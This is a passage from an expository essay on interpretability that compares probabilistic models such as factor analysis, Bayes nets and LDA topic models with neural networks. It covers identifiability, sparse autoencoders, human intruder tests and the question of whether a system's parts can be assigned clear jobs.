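Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, turned this into an impossibility theorem about disentanglement. A representation is disentangled, roughly, if a change in one factor behind the data, such as the colour of an object, changes only one number in the representation. The theorem states that for any model with two or more independent hidden variables, there are infinitely many others that give the same distribution over the data but whose hidden variables each depend on all of the original ones. A method that uses only the data can't tell these models apart, and if its representation is disentangled with respect to one of them, it is entangled with respect to another.

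They also tested how much this matters in practice. They trained six kinds of variational autoencoder designed to produce disentangled representations, on seven sets of artificial or simple images whose true factors were known. They used six settings for each method and 50 random starting points for each setting, which gave more than 12,000 models. They scored each model with six measures of disentanglement. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random starting point.

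Finding a good model among the 12,000 requires knowing the true factors, because the measures use them. Locatello and colleagues tried to get around this by taking the settings that scored best on one data set and testing them on another, with a different measure. These settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 54.9% of trials, barely better than chance.

The theorem is about arbitrary data, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that leads some methods to the right solution. The experiment therefore adds to the theorem by showing that these six methods couldn't rely on whatever helpful structure the images had. Better methods or richer data might give better results. The result counts equally against both families, because a variational autoencoder is both a probabilistic model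 and a neural network.

### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

Khemakhem and colleagues restore identifiability by adding an observed variable, such as a class label or the time of each observation. They assume that the hidden variables are independent once we know the observed variable's value, and that their distributions change with it in sufficiently varied ways.

Suppose the tests came from two schools and the factors are again normally distributed. At the first school, a₁ has a variance of 4 and a₂ a variance of 1, and at the second the variances are swapped. The two factors are independent within each school, but the covariance of b₁ and b₂ is (1 − 4) / 2 = −1.5 at the first school and +1.5 at the second. Assuming that the true factors are independent within each school therefore rules out b₁ and b₂. If the schools had differed only in their pupils' average skills, this wouldn't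 have worked, because a rotation would have left the factors uncorrelated in both. Khemakhem and colleagues have to exclude a similar case to get their strongest result, which is that each hidden variable can be recovered separately, although its order and scale may have changed. On artificial data with known hidden variables, their method came close to the true joint distribution, but an ordinary variational autoencoder didn't.

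The additional variable can also make it possible to recover the hidden variables with a neural network that isn't set up as a probabilistic model of the data. In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) train a classifier to distinguish real pairs of data and additional variable from pairs in which the additional variable has been replaced at random. They prove that, under their assumptions, this recovers the hidden variables.

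Interventions are another source of information. To find out whether the arrow runs from rain to wet ground, we can pour water on the ground and see whether it rains. Hidden factors are harder to test this way, because nobody can change a₂ directly. If a tutor's lessons improve arithmetic and word problems but not vocabulary, this favours the description with a separate numerical skill only if we assume that the lessons affect a single factor. The other description fits the same result if the lessons raise both b₁ and b₂.

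Researchers can also assume sparsity, meaning that each observation depends on few hidden variables. The loadings on a₁ and a₂ contain two zeros, while those on b₁ and b₂ contain only one. No rotation gives more than two, and the only others that give two swap the original factors or reverse their signs. Someone who prefers the sparsest description will therefore choose verbal and numerical skill. But if general ability is what really differs between pupils, the test scores will be the same and she will choose the wrong description. Assuming sparsity gives her a unique answer, but she needs some other reason to think that the assumption is true of pupils.

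### Networks that compute the same thing

Neural networks also have symmetries. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves the network's function unchanged, much as renumbering its groups leaves a mixture model unchanged. We can also rescale a unit by doubling its activation and halving the weight on it. In the small network for wet ground, the term −0.71 × g(rain + sprinkler − 1) equals −0.355 × g(2 × rain + 2 × sprinkler − 2). Neither swapping nor rescaling affects what a unit tracks.

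But networks can also differ in more important ways and still compute the same thing. This one gives the same four probabilities of wet ground as the original:

P(wet) = 0.8 × g(rain + sprinkler) − 0.61 × g(rain + sprinkler − 1) + 0.1 × g(rain − sprinkler)

With rain alone, the output is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. With the sprinkler alone it is 0.8, and with both it is 1.6 − 0.61 = 0.99. The original network had one unit for rain, one for the sprinkler and one for both together. In this network, the first unit counts the causes, the second again detects both together, and the third detects rain without the sprinkler. So the outputs on the four possible inputs don't determine what the hidden units stand for.

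For the last layer of a language model, mathematicians can say rather precisely how much the outputs determine. A language model turns the text so far, x, into a list of numbers called an embedding, e(x). Each token y (a word or piece of a word that might come next) has a list of its own, v(y). The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results to get a score, and turns the scores into probabilities:

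P(y | x) = exp(e(x) · v(y)) / (sum of exp(e(x) · v(y′)) over all tokens y′)

If e(x) = (2, 0) and v(y) = (1, 0), the score is 2. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (1.41, −1.41) and (0.71, −0.71), and the score is still 2. Factor analysis allows the same freedom to rotate. Language models allow even more freedom, because any reversible linear map of the embeddings, including one that stretches some directions, leaves the scores unchanged if the token lists are changed to compensate.

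Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues proved in 2021 that if two models with equally long lists make identical predictions for all texts, then under some conditions their embeddings differ only by a linear map. The main condition is that the embeddings and the token lists each use all the available dimensions. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops this condition and the requirement of equal length. In its version, the linear map only has to match the parts of the embeddings that affect predictions, and the other parts can differ in any way.

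Their result helps explain why researchers keep finding the same linear patterns in different language models. Under suitable conditions, if a linear probe can read from one model's embedding of a text how the model would answer the question "Is the text written in English?" added at the end, then a linear probe can do the same for every model with the same predictions. Some other patterns can differ between such models. In many models, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest", but in another model with the same predictions, the two steps may be parallel only in the dimensions that affect predictions.

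The theorem requires two models to make identical predictions, which real models never do. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that nearly identical predictions aren't enough for its conclusion to hold. They take a model whose token vectors all have the same length, and build a second one by reassigning these vectors to different tokens and moving the embeddings to match. Both models give the highest probability to the same token. Lengthening the vectors makes both models more certain, so their predictions grow more alike, but no linear map turns one set of embeddings into the other.

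This also happens in practice. Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and some that performed similarly well had quite different representations. They also found a stricter measure of the distance between predictions, based on the logarithms of the probabilities. Models whose predictions are close by this measure must have similar representations. On artificial data, wider networks were closer by this measure. So representations may become more nearly unique as networks grow, but the theorem about identical predictions doesn't show this.

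### Choosing features by sparsity

Even a perfect match up to a linear map does not determine which directions in the embedding to treat as features. Researchers often choose these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The autoencoder relies on the same assumption used to identify a₁ and a₂.

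The assumption doesn't always produce a unique answer. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and the autoencoder can use at most two at a time. It can represent the activations (1, 1) as the sum of the first two directions or as about 1.41 times the third. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove more generally that for some dictionaries, two equally accurate autoencoders will use different features for the same activations. A stable dictionary therefore isn't enough to guarantee a unique answer.

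The older theory of sparse models remedies this by requiring any small set of directions in the dictionary to be nearly at right angles. Nobody can check this directly for a realistic autoencoder, since there are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 directions out of 4,096. Nelson and colleagues check only combinations that occur in the data. Two training runs will find nearly the same features, up to order and sign, if the directions within each of these combinations are nearly at right angles, the reconstruction is accurate, and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations (no two always appear together, for example).

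Nelson and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from 4,096 known directions. Two runs of a standard autoencoder agreed on only 11% of the features that either used for a given input. With three changes suggested by the theory, the runs agreed on 99.7%. The same three changes didn't help on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. Agreement there went from 40% to 38%, although one of the changes alone raised it to 63%. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution.

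*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that sparsity can make features identifiable even if there are more features than dimensions and nobody knows how many there are. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), however, sparse autoencoders recover the true features only partly unless those features are extremely sparse. These results are compatible, because the data can determine the features uniquely even if sparse autoencoders don't fully recover them.

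Agreement between training runs also doesn't show that the features are the right ones. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes consistent representations from consistently "correct" ones, which recover something in the process that produced the data. Consistency is much easier to test, because researchers can train a model twice but usually have no list of the true features to compare it with. Correctness also requires consistency, since two conflicting sets of features can't both be correct.

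### Many explanations of one network

So far, the question has been whether data determine a model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether knowing every weight in a network is enough to determine its explanation. They trained tiny networks to compute logical functions so that they could list all the candidate explanations instead of searching for a good one.

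Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tried the two strategies that researchers commonly use on larger networks. One is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then interpret its units. They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly. On average, they found 535.8 ways per circuit to read its units as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", consistently with their activations, or about 45,500 ways in total.

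The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for parts of the network that match its variables under interchange interventions. Testing only two algorithms for "exclusive or" this way produced 159 perfect matches in the network, including some for each algorithm.

When they repeated the experiment with hidden layers of two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm strategy. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but using more than four functions did not reduce it further. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

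The problem is probably less serious than these numbers suggest. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm and differ only in where they place it in the network. But a network may contain two copies of an algorithm, in which case both explanations are true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false discoveries in the field, calls this overdetermination and recommends more targeted interventions. For example, a researcher can switch off each copy separately and then both together. If the network fails only when both are off, the right explanation includes both copies.

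This doesn't help if two different algorithms fit the same units equally well. Preferring the simplest explanation might help, but in these experiments simplicity didn't single one out. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that a researcher should reject a completely different explanation just because it involves one more unit. They grant that their networks are tiny and larger ones may behave differently, but think anyone who expects a difference should show why. *Parasite Features* and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) both conclude from such results that a match under intervention isn't enough.

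One reply is that explanations don't need to be unique if they help people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues take this reply seriously, noting that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things but make the same predictions. The reply seems reasonable as long as the explanations also make the same predictions about every change somebody might want to make. The two descriptions of the pupils matched on all test scores but differed on what a tutor could achieve by changing one factor.

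### Uniqueness and human-readable meaning

The same kinds of assumption can settle what hidden variables track in probabilistic models and in neural networks. Whether the model is a factor analysis, a variational autoencoder or a language model, researchers need additional observations, interventions or a preference for sparse solutions. Stating a joint distribution doesn't replace any of these, so in this respect the gap between the two families isn't one of kind.

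A person who builds a probabilistic model by hand can easily add assumptions. If a psychologist is confident that the vocabulary test doesn't depend on numerical skill, she can fix the test's loading on that skill at zero, which rules out the rotation by 45 degrees. Nobody knows which weights in a language model could be fixed at zero on similar grounds, but nobody would know this for a factor model with thousands of hidden factors learned from images either.

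The results of Méloux and colleagues come closer to revealing a real difference between the two kinds of model. They show that researchers who have to divide up a neural network themselves may find many divisions that work, which strengthens the objection to Wentworth that a Bayes net comes already divided into variables. But this advantage holds only for Bayes nets that don't spread each concept over many nodes.

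Uniqueness also doesn't make a hidden variable interpretable. Marconato and colleagues note that their linear patterns need not involve meaningful words. The step from "1fv0sywi" to "eq2op3te" could be parallel to the step between two other random strings, and every model with the same predictions would share this pattern in the dimensions that matter. Similarly, the method of Khemakhem and colleagues might recover a hidden variable perfectly, but its values might not correspond to any concept researchers have.

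A hidden variable can be readable even when other variables would fit the data equally well. A teacher can understand both "verbal and numerical skill" and "general ability and a leaning towards numbers", and the test scores give her no reason to prefer either. If she sees only one of these descriptions, she may mistake its clarity for evidence that it is true.

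## How well people can name the variables that training produces

A teacher can name the hidden variable whether it is "verbal skill" or "general ability", but other hidden variables may not suggest any name. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly for topic models, which are probabilistic models that describe a large collection of documents using a few dozen or a few hundred themes, called topics. A person chooses the number of topics, and an algorithm determines what they are. Topic models therefore show whether probabilistic form helps readers when nobody picked the hidden variables in advance.

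### What a topic is

The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003. In LDA, a topic is a probability distribution over words, and each document has its own mixture of topics. The model ignores word order and treats each word in a document as if it had been produced by drawing a topic at random from the document's mixture, then drawing a word at random from that topic.

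Suppose an article about an auction is 70% topic 1 and 30% topic 2. The word "museum" has a probability of 0.04 in topic 1 and 0.001 in topic 2, so the probability that any given word of the article is "museum" is

0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0283

The word "sale" has a probability of 0.002 in topic 1 and 0.02 in topic 2. If "sale" appears in the article, the probability that it came from topic 2 is 0.006 / (0.0014 + 0.006), or about 0.81.

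The data contain only the words, so the algorithm has to infer the topics, the mixture of topics in each document, and the topic each word came from. For each topic, it returns a list of thousands of word probabilities, and people usually read only the most probable words. One topic learned from New York Times articles had "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting" at the top, and most people would readily call it "art". Another, with "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis" at the top, is harder to name.

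Many users of topic models name their topics. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, examined a sample of studies that used topic models in fields such as medicine, sociology and history. In 94% of the studies, the researchers wanted to discover categories for people to use, and in 68% of those, they named the topics.

### Spotting the word that doesn't belong

Both New York Times topics come from *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009), which tested whether people can make sense of topics. Chang and colleagues took the five most probable words of a topic and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. They shuffled the six words and asked people which one didn't belong. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", nearly everyone picks "apple". If the topic has no theme, people have to guess, and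 they find the intruder about one time in six.

The test measures whether strangers can see what a topic's main words have in common. They would need to see this before they could name the topic, but the test doesn't ask them to name it. For the topic about legislation, seven of the eight participants chose "taxis" as the word that didn't belong, although it was one of the model's main words for that topic.

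A second test measured whether topics fit the documents. People read the title and first few sentences of an article and saw four topics, three to which the model gave a high probability in that article and one to which it gave a low probability. They had to pick out the one that didn't belong. They did well on an article about the Lindy Hop, a dance, and badly on one called "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce.

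Chang and colleagues compared LDA with two other probabilistic topic models: pLSI, an older model that makes no assumption about how topic mixtures vary between documents, and the correlated topic model, which allows some topics to occur together more often than others. They fitted all three to the same 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics, and recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs.

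The correlated topic model was usually the best at predicting the words of new articles. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, it gave each word on average about 4% more probability than LDA did. But its topics scored worst in the tests with people, and LDA's usually scored best. Across all the models, those that predicted better tended to score lower on the word test. Adding topics generally improved prediction, but Chang and colleagues suggest that finer topics are less useful to people.

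The test may explain part of the correlated model's poor result, because an intruder taken from one topic may not look out of place in another that often occurs with it. The comparison also had only eight people per task, which made it less reliable. Still, people found some of the three models more readable than others, even though all three were probabilistic and had the same task, data, number of topics and kind of hidden variable. Neither fitting a topic model nor training a neural network rewards topics or hidden units that people can understand.

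### Classical and neural topic models

Newer topic models use neural networks, and their inventors often claim that the topics are easier to interpret. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) examined forty papers that introduced such models and found that none included human judgements of whether the topics were coherent. The papers used automatic scores instead, usually one that rates a topic highly if its main words often appear near each other in a large collection of text. Researchers had checked that score against human judgements only for the older models.

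The study then used human judges to compare LDA with two neural topic models. It fitted all three to New York Times and Wikipedia articles, preparing the text the same way and giving each model 50 topics and 164 attempts at finding good settings. At least fifteen people judged each topic. Some looked for intruder words, and others rated how well the words went together on a scale from 1 to 3.

D-VAE, one of the neural models, clearly did best on the automatic score. But the differences were small when people judged the models, with D-VAE doing better on the intruder task and LDA getting better ratings. Average accuracy at finding intruders was between 0.7 and 0.8, and average ratings were between 2.5 and 2.8.

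This experiment comes closest, of all those on readability, to a controlled comparison of the two families, because the documents, the number of hidden variables and the way people saw them were all the same. But the neural models were hybrids. D-VAE is a variational autoencoder that models how topics produce words in much the same way as LDA. The main difference is that its word weights don't have to be probabilities that add up to 1. A neural network infers each document's mixture of topics from its words. The experiment therefore shows that fitting a topic model with a neural network made little difference to how readable its topics were. It can't show how readable the variables are in a neural network that has no topics built in.

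Hoyle and colleagues found a larger difference in stability. They fitted LDA and four neural topic models to Wikipedia articles and summaries of US congressional bills, running each model ten times with different settings. For each pair of runs, they matched the topics and measured the distance between their word rankings, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The average distance was 0.22 to 0.41 for LDA and 0.38 to 0.84 for the neural models, depending on the data and the number of topics.

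People may still give a topic the same name when its word list changes between runs. LDA had a topic about storms in every run, and even the least similar version shared nine of its ten main words with the first. D-VAE's least similar version included "dvorak", "southwestward" and "intensifying". Most people could probably still tell that it was about the weather, though they might need to look up "dvorak", which refers to a technique for estimating the strength of tropical cyclones.

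LDA's topics were also closer to categories that people had made. With 50 topics, LDA's agreement with the bills' official subjects was 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the neural models scored 0.16 to 0.26. On Wikipedia the gap was much smaller, with LDA at 0.32 and the neural models at 0.26 to 0.31. When Hoyle and colleagues chose good default settings and changed only the random starting point, the neural models improved, but LDA stayed ahead in most comparisons.

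Later studies differ on whether neural topic models are better than LDA. In *Improving the TENOR of Labeling* (2024), Li, Mao and colleagues gave 60 people an hour to invent categories for congressional bills and sort the bills into them. Some people used LDA, some used a supervised version of LDA, some used the contextualized topic model, which relies on a pretrained language model, and some had no topic model. People with the contextualized model produced the categories closest to those of political scientists. Hoyle and colleagues had tested the same model on congressional bills and found it worse than LDA. In simulations, Li and colleagues found LDA competitive with two other neural models, although both had higher automatic scores. *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (2025) reports another simulation, on three data sets, in which LDA grouped documents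 better than several neural models, including the contextualized one.

The order of the models therefore depends on the task and the measure. If the classical form of LDA gave people something that neural topic models lack, we would expect it to have a more consistent advantage. The contextualized model also uses a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, so even where it succeeds, the reason may be the pretraining rather than the model's form.

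### Superposition

A topic model at least has one number per topic. In a neural network not designed as one, it isn't clear which numbers people should try to name. A single unit often responds to unrelated things. One, for example, responds to cat heads, car bodies and bees. Many researchers explain this by superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction in its activations instead of its own unit.

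Suppose a network uses two units to represent three features, A, B and C, and gives them directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activations are the sum of the directions of the features that are on. Later layers read off a feature by multiplying the activations by its direction, entry by entry, and adding up the results.

| Features that are on | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
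|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If later layers discard negative readings, they can recover which features are on, unless all three are on at once. Superposition therefore works well when few features are on at a time. Nobody could name the first unit, because all three features change its value.

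*Model Directions, Not Words* (Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2025) states the general hypothesis, in which every list of activations is a constant plus a weighted sum of directions, with few nonzero weights. There are many more directions than units, the directions are nearly at right angles, and each corresponds to a feature that people can interpret. The last condition assumes what is in question here. A network could store many features in superposition even if some of them matched no human concept.

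Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover the directions. Each hidden unit computes the strength of one feature, and the autoencoder reconstructs the activations from these strengths. Training makes the reconstruction accurate, with a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero. To name a feature, researchers usually collect the passages of text where it is strongest and ask a language model what those passages have in common.

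LDA doesn't need this extra step because its topics are already separate variables. But a topic can still be incoherent, like the one with "taxis".

### The intruder test on network features

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) adapts Chang and colleagues' test to sparse autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose trained four autoencoders on SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. For each feature, they took four short passages that activated it and one that didn't, highlighted the relevant words, and asked which passage was the odd one out. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can intuitively tell where it will be active, even if nobody can describe its meaning in a short phrase.

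People were right 65% of the time across 56 features, compared with 20% for guessing. Their accuracy was over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on one in seven. When all four passages came from the 10% of cases where the feature was most active, accuracy rose to 78%.

Both types of hidden variable have been through much the same test, but with different numbers of options. To compare the results, we can rescale the scores so that guessing is 0 and perfection is 1. On this scale, people scored between 0.64 and 0.76 for topic models in the 2021 study. For SmolLM2's features, they scored (0.65 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 0.56, overall, and about 0.73 for the strongest activations. The 0.73 is probably the fairer figure to compare with the topic scores, because the topic tests used only the words at the top of each list.

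On these numbers, people understand the features of a small language model about as well as they understand topics. The comparison is rough because the first test used single words and participants recruited online, while in the second Paulo and Belrose themselves judged passages with highlighting. They also had to train a sparse autoencoder to get features that people could judge at all, so their result is little evidence of how well people understand the network's own units.

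The passages where a feature is strongest can also mislead people about what it tracks. Paulo and Belrose had a language model compare passages with different levels of activation, and it could pick out a weak activation among four strong ones 51% of the time. If a feature only recorded whether something was present, weak and strong cases should have looked the same. A name based on the strongest cases may therefore be wrong for many of the others.

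Names that a language model supplies need checking too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes features that were particularly informative for various classification tasks. The best feature for telling whether a historical figure was male had the description "references to female individuals", which makes sense. But some other descriptions were incorrect, and some features seemed unrelated to the task they helped with.

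Thomas Heap and colleagues reported a more worrying result in 2025. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, and the features got automatic interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. One likely reason is that even a random network passes on some information about which word it has just received, so a feature can respond reliably to that word. The feature's name would accurately describe the text, but not anything the network had learned. Topics don't have quite this problem, since people use topic models to learn about the text.

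People do worse when the subject is unfamiliar. Boltz-1 is a neural network that predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), only 61 of 141 features scored significantly above chance on an intruder test. The sample left out the most and least frequently active features, so the share for all features may differ. But the result fits the earlier point that a variable can track something nobody has a concept for.

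That study also looked at whether stable features, those that reappear in different training runs, are easier to interpret. Stable and unstable features were equally interpretable in a first comparison, which matched them by how often they were active. In a broader sample, stable features were easier to interpret, but part of the difference came from features for single amino acids, which were bound to be both stable and easy to name. Choosing stable features may therefore be a poor way to find interpretable ones. Many features also don't reappear, as Nelson and colleagues found with Pythia-160M.

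### Sparse autoencoders as topic models

The similar scores for topics and features may not be a coincidence. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2025) argues that a sparse autoencoder is a topic model for lists of activations. If this is right, people who name a network's features are naming the hidden variables of a probabilistic model.

This model differs from LDA in what a topic produces. A document is an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text or image. Each topic is a direction, and each draw from a topic produces a small step in roughly that direction instead of a word. The embedding is the sum of these steps plus random noise.

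Girrbach and Akata then make three assumptions: that there are very many steps and each is tiny, that all steps from a topic point in exactly the same direction, and that the total strengths of different topics are independent once the document's mixture is given. Finding the most probable strengths for an embedding then means minimising

(reconstruction error)² / 2σ² + β × (sum of the strengths)

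where σ² is the variance of the noise and β says how strongly the model expects the total strength to be small. This is the usual training objective of one common type of sparse autoencoder.

An example with one topic shows what the second term does. Let σ² be 1 and β be 0.5, and suppose an embedding extends 3 units in the topic's direction. A strength of 3 would reconstruct it perfectly, and the two terms would add up to 1.5. A strength of 2.5 gives the minimum total, 0.125 + 1.25 = 1.375. If the embedding extends only 0.4 units, the best strength is 0. An engineer would call the second term a penalty that switches off weak features, and a statistician would interpret the same term as a prior belief that large strengths are rare.

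Statisticians have long read penalties of this type as priors, so the connection to probabilistic models in general is solid, but the connection to LDA is looser. One step of the derivation treats a quantity called κ as large, so that the strengths in a document closely follow its mixture, but the final formula requires κ to be 1. The argument also covers only the objective, and a real sparse autoencoder estimates all the strengths in a single pass, which may not give the most probable ones. The topics in this model are directions with no words attached, so Girrbach and Akata have to learn which words go with each feature in a separate step.

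To test the idea, they merged a sparse autoencoder's features into 50 to 500 topics and compared these with the topics of eight neural topic models on five collections of text. In an intruder test, a language model had to pick the word that didn't belong from a set of six. For their topics, it was right 54% of the time with 50 topics and 40% with 500. The best rival scored 45% with 50 topics. They didn't include classical LDA, so the experiment can't show whether their method improves on it.

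Whatever its weak points, the derivation makes it harder to argue that the two families' hidden variables differ in kind. A trained sparse autoencoder can be described as a neural network or as an approximate inference method for a probabilistic model, and the choice of description doesn't change how easy its features are to name.

Girrbach and Akata also think of a feature as a theme that helps describe an embedding, and they doubt that single features work well as controls for changing what a network does. In terms of Harding's conditions, a feature may carry information that the network doesn't use in the way the feature's name suggests.

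### The same topic model with different inputs

Zheng and colleagues, whose group includes Blei, combined the two approaches differently. They left LDA unchanged but applied it to counts of how often each sparse-autoencoder feature was strongly active while a language model, Gemma 2, processed each document. These counts replaced the usual word counts. Each topic is then a distribution over features, and people interpret it by reading the features' descriptions.

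For a poem by Phillis Wheatley about being brought from Africa to America, both versions found a religious topic. The word version's other main topics were broad poetic themes. The feature version also found a topic about historical and civic matters and another about race and cultural identity.

They ran both versions on eight collections of text, with the same number of topics for each collection, and had a language model look for an intruder among six items:

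| Collection | LDA on words | LDA on features |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Summaries of bills | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Business reviews | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| News articles | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Short emotional comments | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Poems | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Creative stories | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Ratings of how well the items went together were less one-sided. The word version did slightly better on four collections, and the feature version did better on the other four, with its largest gains on the reviews, comments and poems. Zheng and colleagues also asked 68 people which topics best captured particular Wikipedia articles and poems. Feature-based topic models, including LDA and two others, came first in three of four comparisons.

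Both columns of the table used the same probabilistic model, LDA, so the model's form can't explain the difference. The columns differed in the vocabulary of LDA's topics. A topic about race and cultural identity is difficult to convey with a list of words from old poems, and easier with descriptions of features.

However, this test did not isolate the effect of vocabulary. The features came from a large language model trained on far more text than the experiment's documents. Zheng and colleagues also used a language model to remove features that looked spurious or irrelevant before fitting any topics. And a phrase may seem clearer than a single word even if it is inaccurate. In a separate test on the bills, the judge preferred the original word lists, apparently because precise legal keywords were more informative than general descriptions.

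Zheng and colleagues also used their topics to influence the language model. They added up the directions of the features in a topic about sport, weighted by their importance, and pushed Gemma 2's activations in that direction. Given the opening "A text about", the model described the history of a place when the push was weak and a college basketball player when it was strong. This doesn't contradict Girrbach and Akata's doubts about single features, because the push combined many features.

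### From named features to a followed answer

Even a complete set of accurate names would not explain how a network gets from its input to its output. In earlier work, Paulo and Belrose replaced a language model's real feature activations with ones predicted from the features' descriptions. If the descriptions captured everything important, the model should have kept working nearly as well, but the results were mostly negative.

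Circuit tracing is a more direct attempt to follow the calculation. Researchers replace parts of a language model with a substitute built from sparse features, then map which features influence which others on the way to a particular answer. Anthropic researchers who published such maps in 2025 wrote that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged for themselves what was satisfying, and the maps describe the substitute, which doesn't match the original model exactly. Their result isn't comparable with an intruder score of 65% or 80%, because it concerns structural interpretability as well as naming. There is also no equivalent figure for Bayes nets, because no one has run a matching test on a large one whose hidden variables came from an algorithm.

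In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described an attempt to make the network itself easier to follow. They trained language models with nearly all weights held at zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. They looked for the smallest part of a network that could still do a simple task, such as closing a quotation in code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. These parts were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text about equally well. In this comparison, "interpretable" meant having a small working part, which makes the calculation easier to trace but doesn't guarantee that every unit in it has a clear meaning.

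Both types of model were neural networks, so the improvement came from changing how they were connected. This change also greatly increased the computation needed for the same performance. The zeros resemble the missing arrows in a Bayes net because each one rules out a direct influence. But training still determined what the remaining units tracked, and the researchers had to work that out afterwards.

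## Dividing a system into parts with assigned jobs

Engineers can know what a part of a system is for without knowing what every variable in it represents. In a robot built around a probabilistic model, a world model describes how the world works, an inference algorithm computes probabilities from it, and a planner uses those probabilities to choose actions. The engineers wrote the algorithm and the planner or took them from a textbook. If they instead train a single neural network to turn camera images directly into movements, it may do all three jobs, but they won't know where it does them, or even whether it does them separately.

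In 2022, a critic of Wentworth's post used this difference to argue that neural networks are much less interpretable than Bayes nets, while accepting that a mass of Bayes-net nodes is hard to read. A system built on a Bayes net has to produce its outputs with an inference algorithm that combines the net's local constraints, whereas a neural network can perform almost any kind of calculation. The critic thought that more structure leaves less room for dangerous calculations and gives people less to inspect.

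This reasoning underlies the thought experiment in which researchers discover that a trained network is running a known inference algorithm on a big Bayes net. People who use a Bayes net directly don't have to make that discovery. Wentworth partly accepted the argument, but replied that a Bayes net without the algorithm is just a circuit, like a neural network.

He is right about the bare graph, but the critic's argument was about the graph and the algorithm together. A neural network also runs a known algorithm, since it multiplies, adds and applies g, layer by layer, but this description doesn't specify what the result should be. The garden network's joint distribution fixes the probability of rain, given wet ground, at 0.49, however anyone computes it, so a program that returns 0.6 is wrong. A hidden layer has no such standard, because nobody has specified what it should compute.

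Knowing the inference algorithm helps only if the Bayes net is simpler than a neural network that does the same job, or if its parts mean more to people. Engineers could rewrite a neural network as a Bayes net with one node per unit. They would then know the inference algorithm but would have learned nothing about the network, and the Bayes net could still perform every dangerous calculation that the original could.

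### Local targets and divided policies

Another participant thought that most people who prefer probabilistic models do so because of two distinctions, both about how far people design a system's parts to do jobs they have defined.

The first is about where the parts come from. Engineers can write a part by hand to reflect facts they know. They can train it for its own accuracy, as when they train a self-driving car's lane detector on images where people have marked the lanes. Or they can train the whole system end to end for its final performance. Most practical systems mix these methods.

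When a lane detector is trained on its own target, engineers can measure its errors in centimetres. Suppose they then train the whole car end to end, and it drives best when it keeps away from parked vehicles. Training may shift the reported lane boundary by 30 centimetres near parked vehicles, because this makes the car steer around them. The car then drives better, but the reported boundary no longer matches the actual one.

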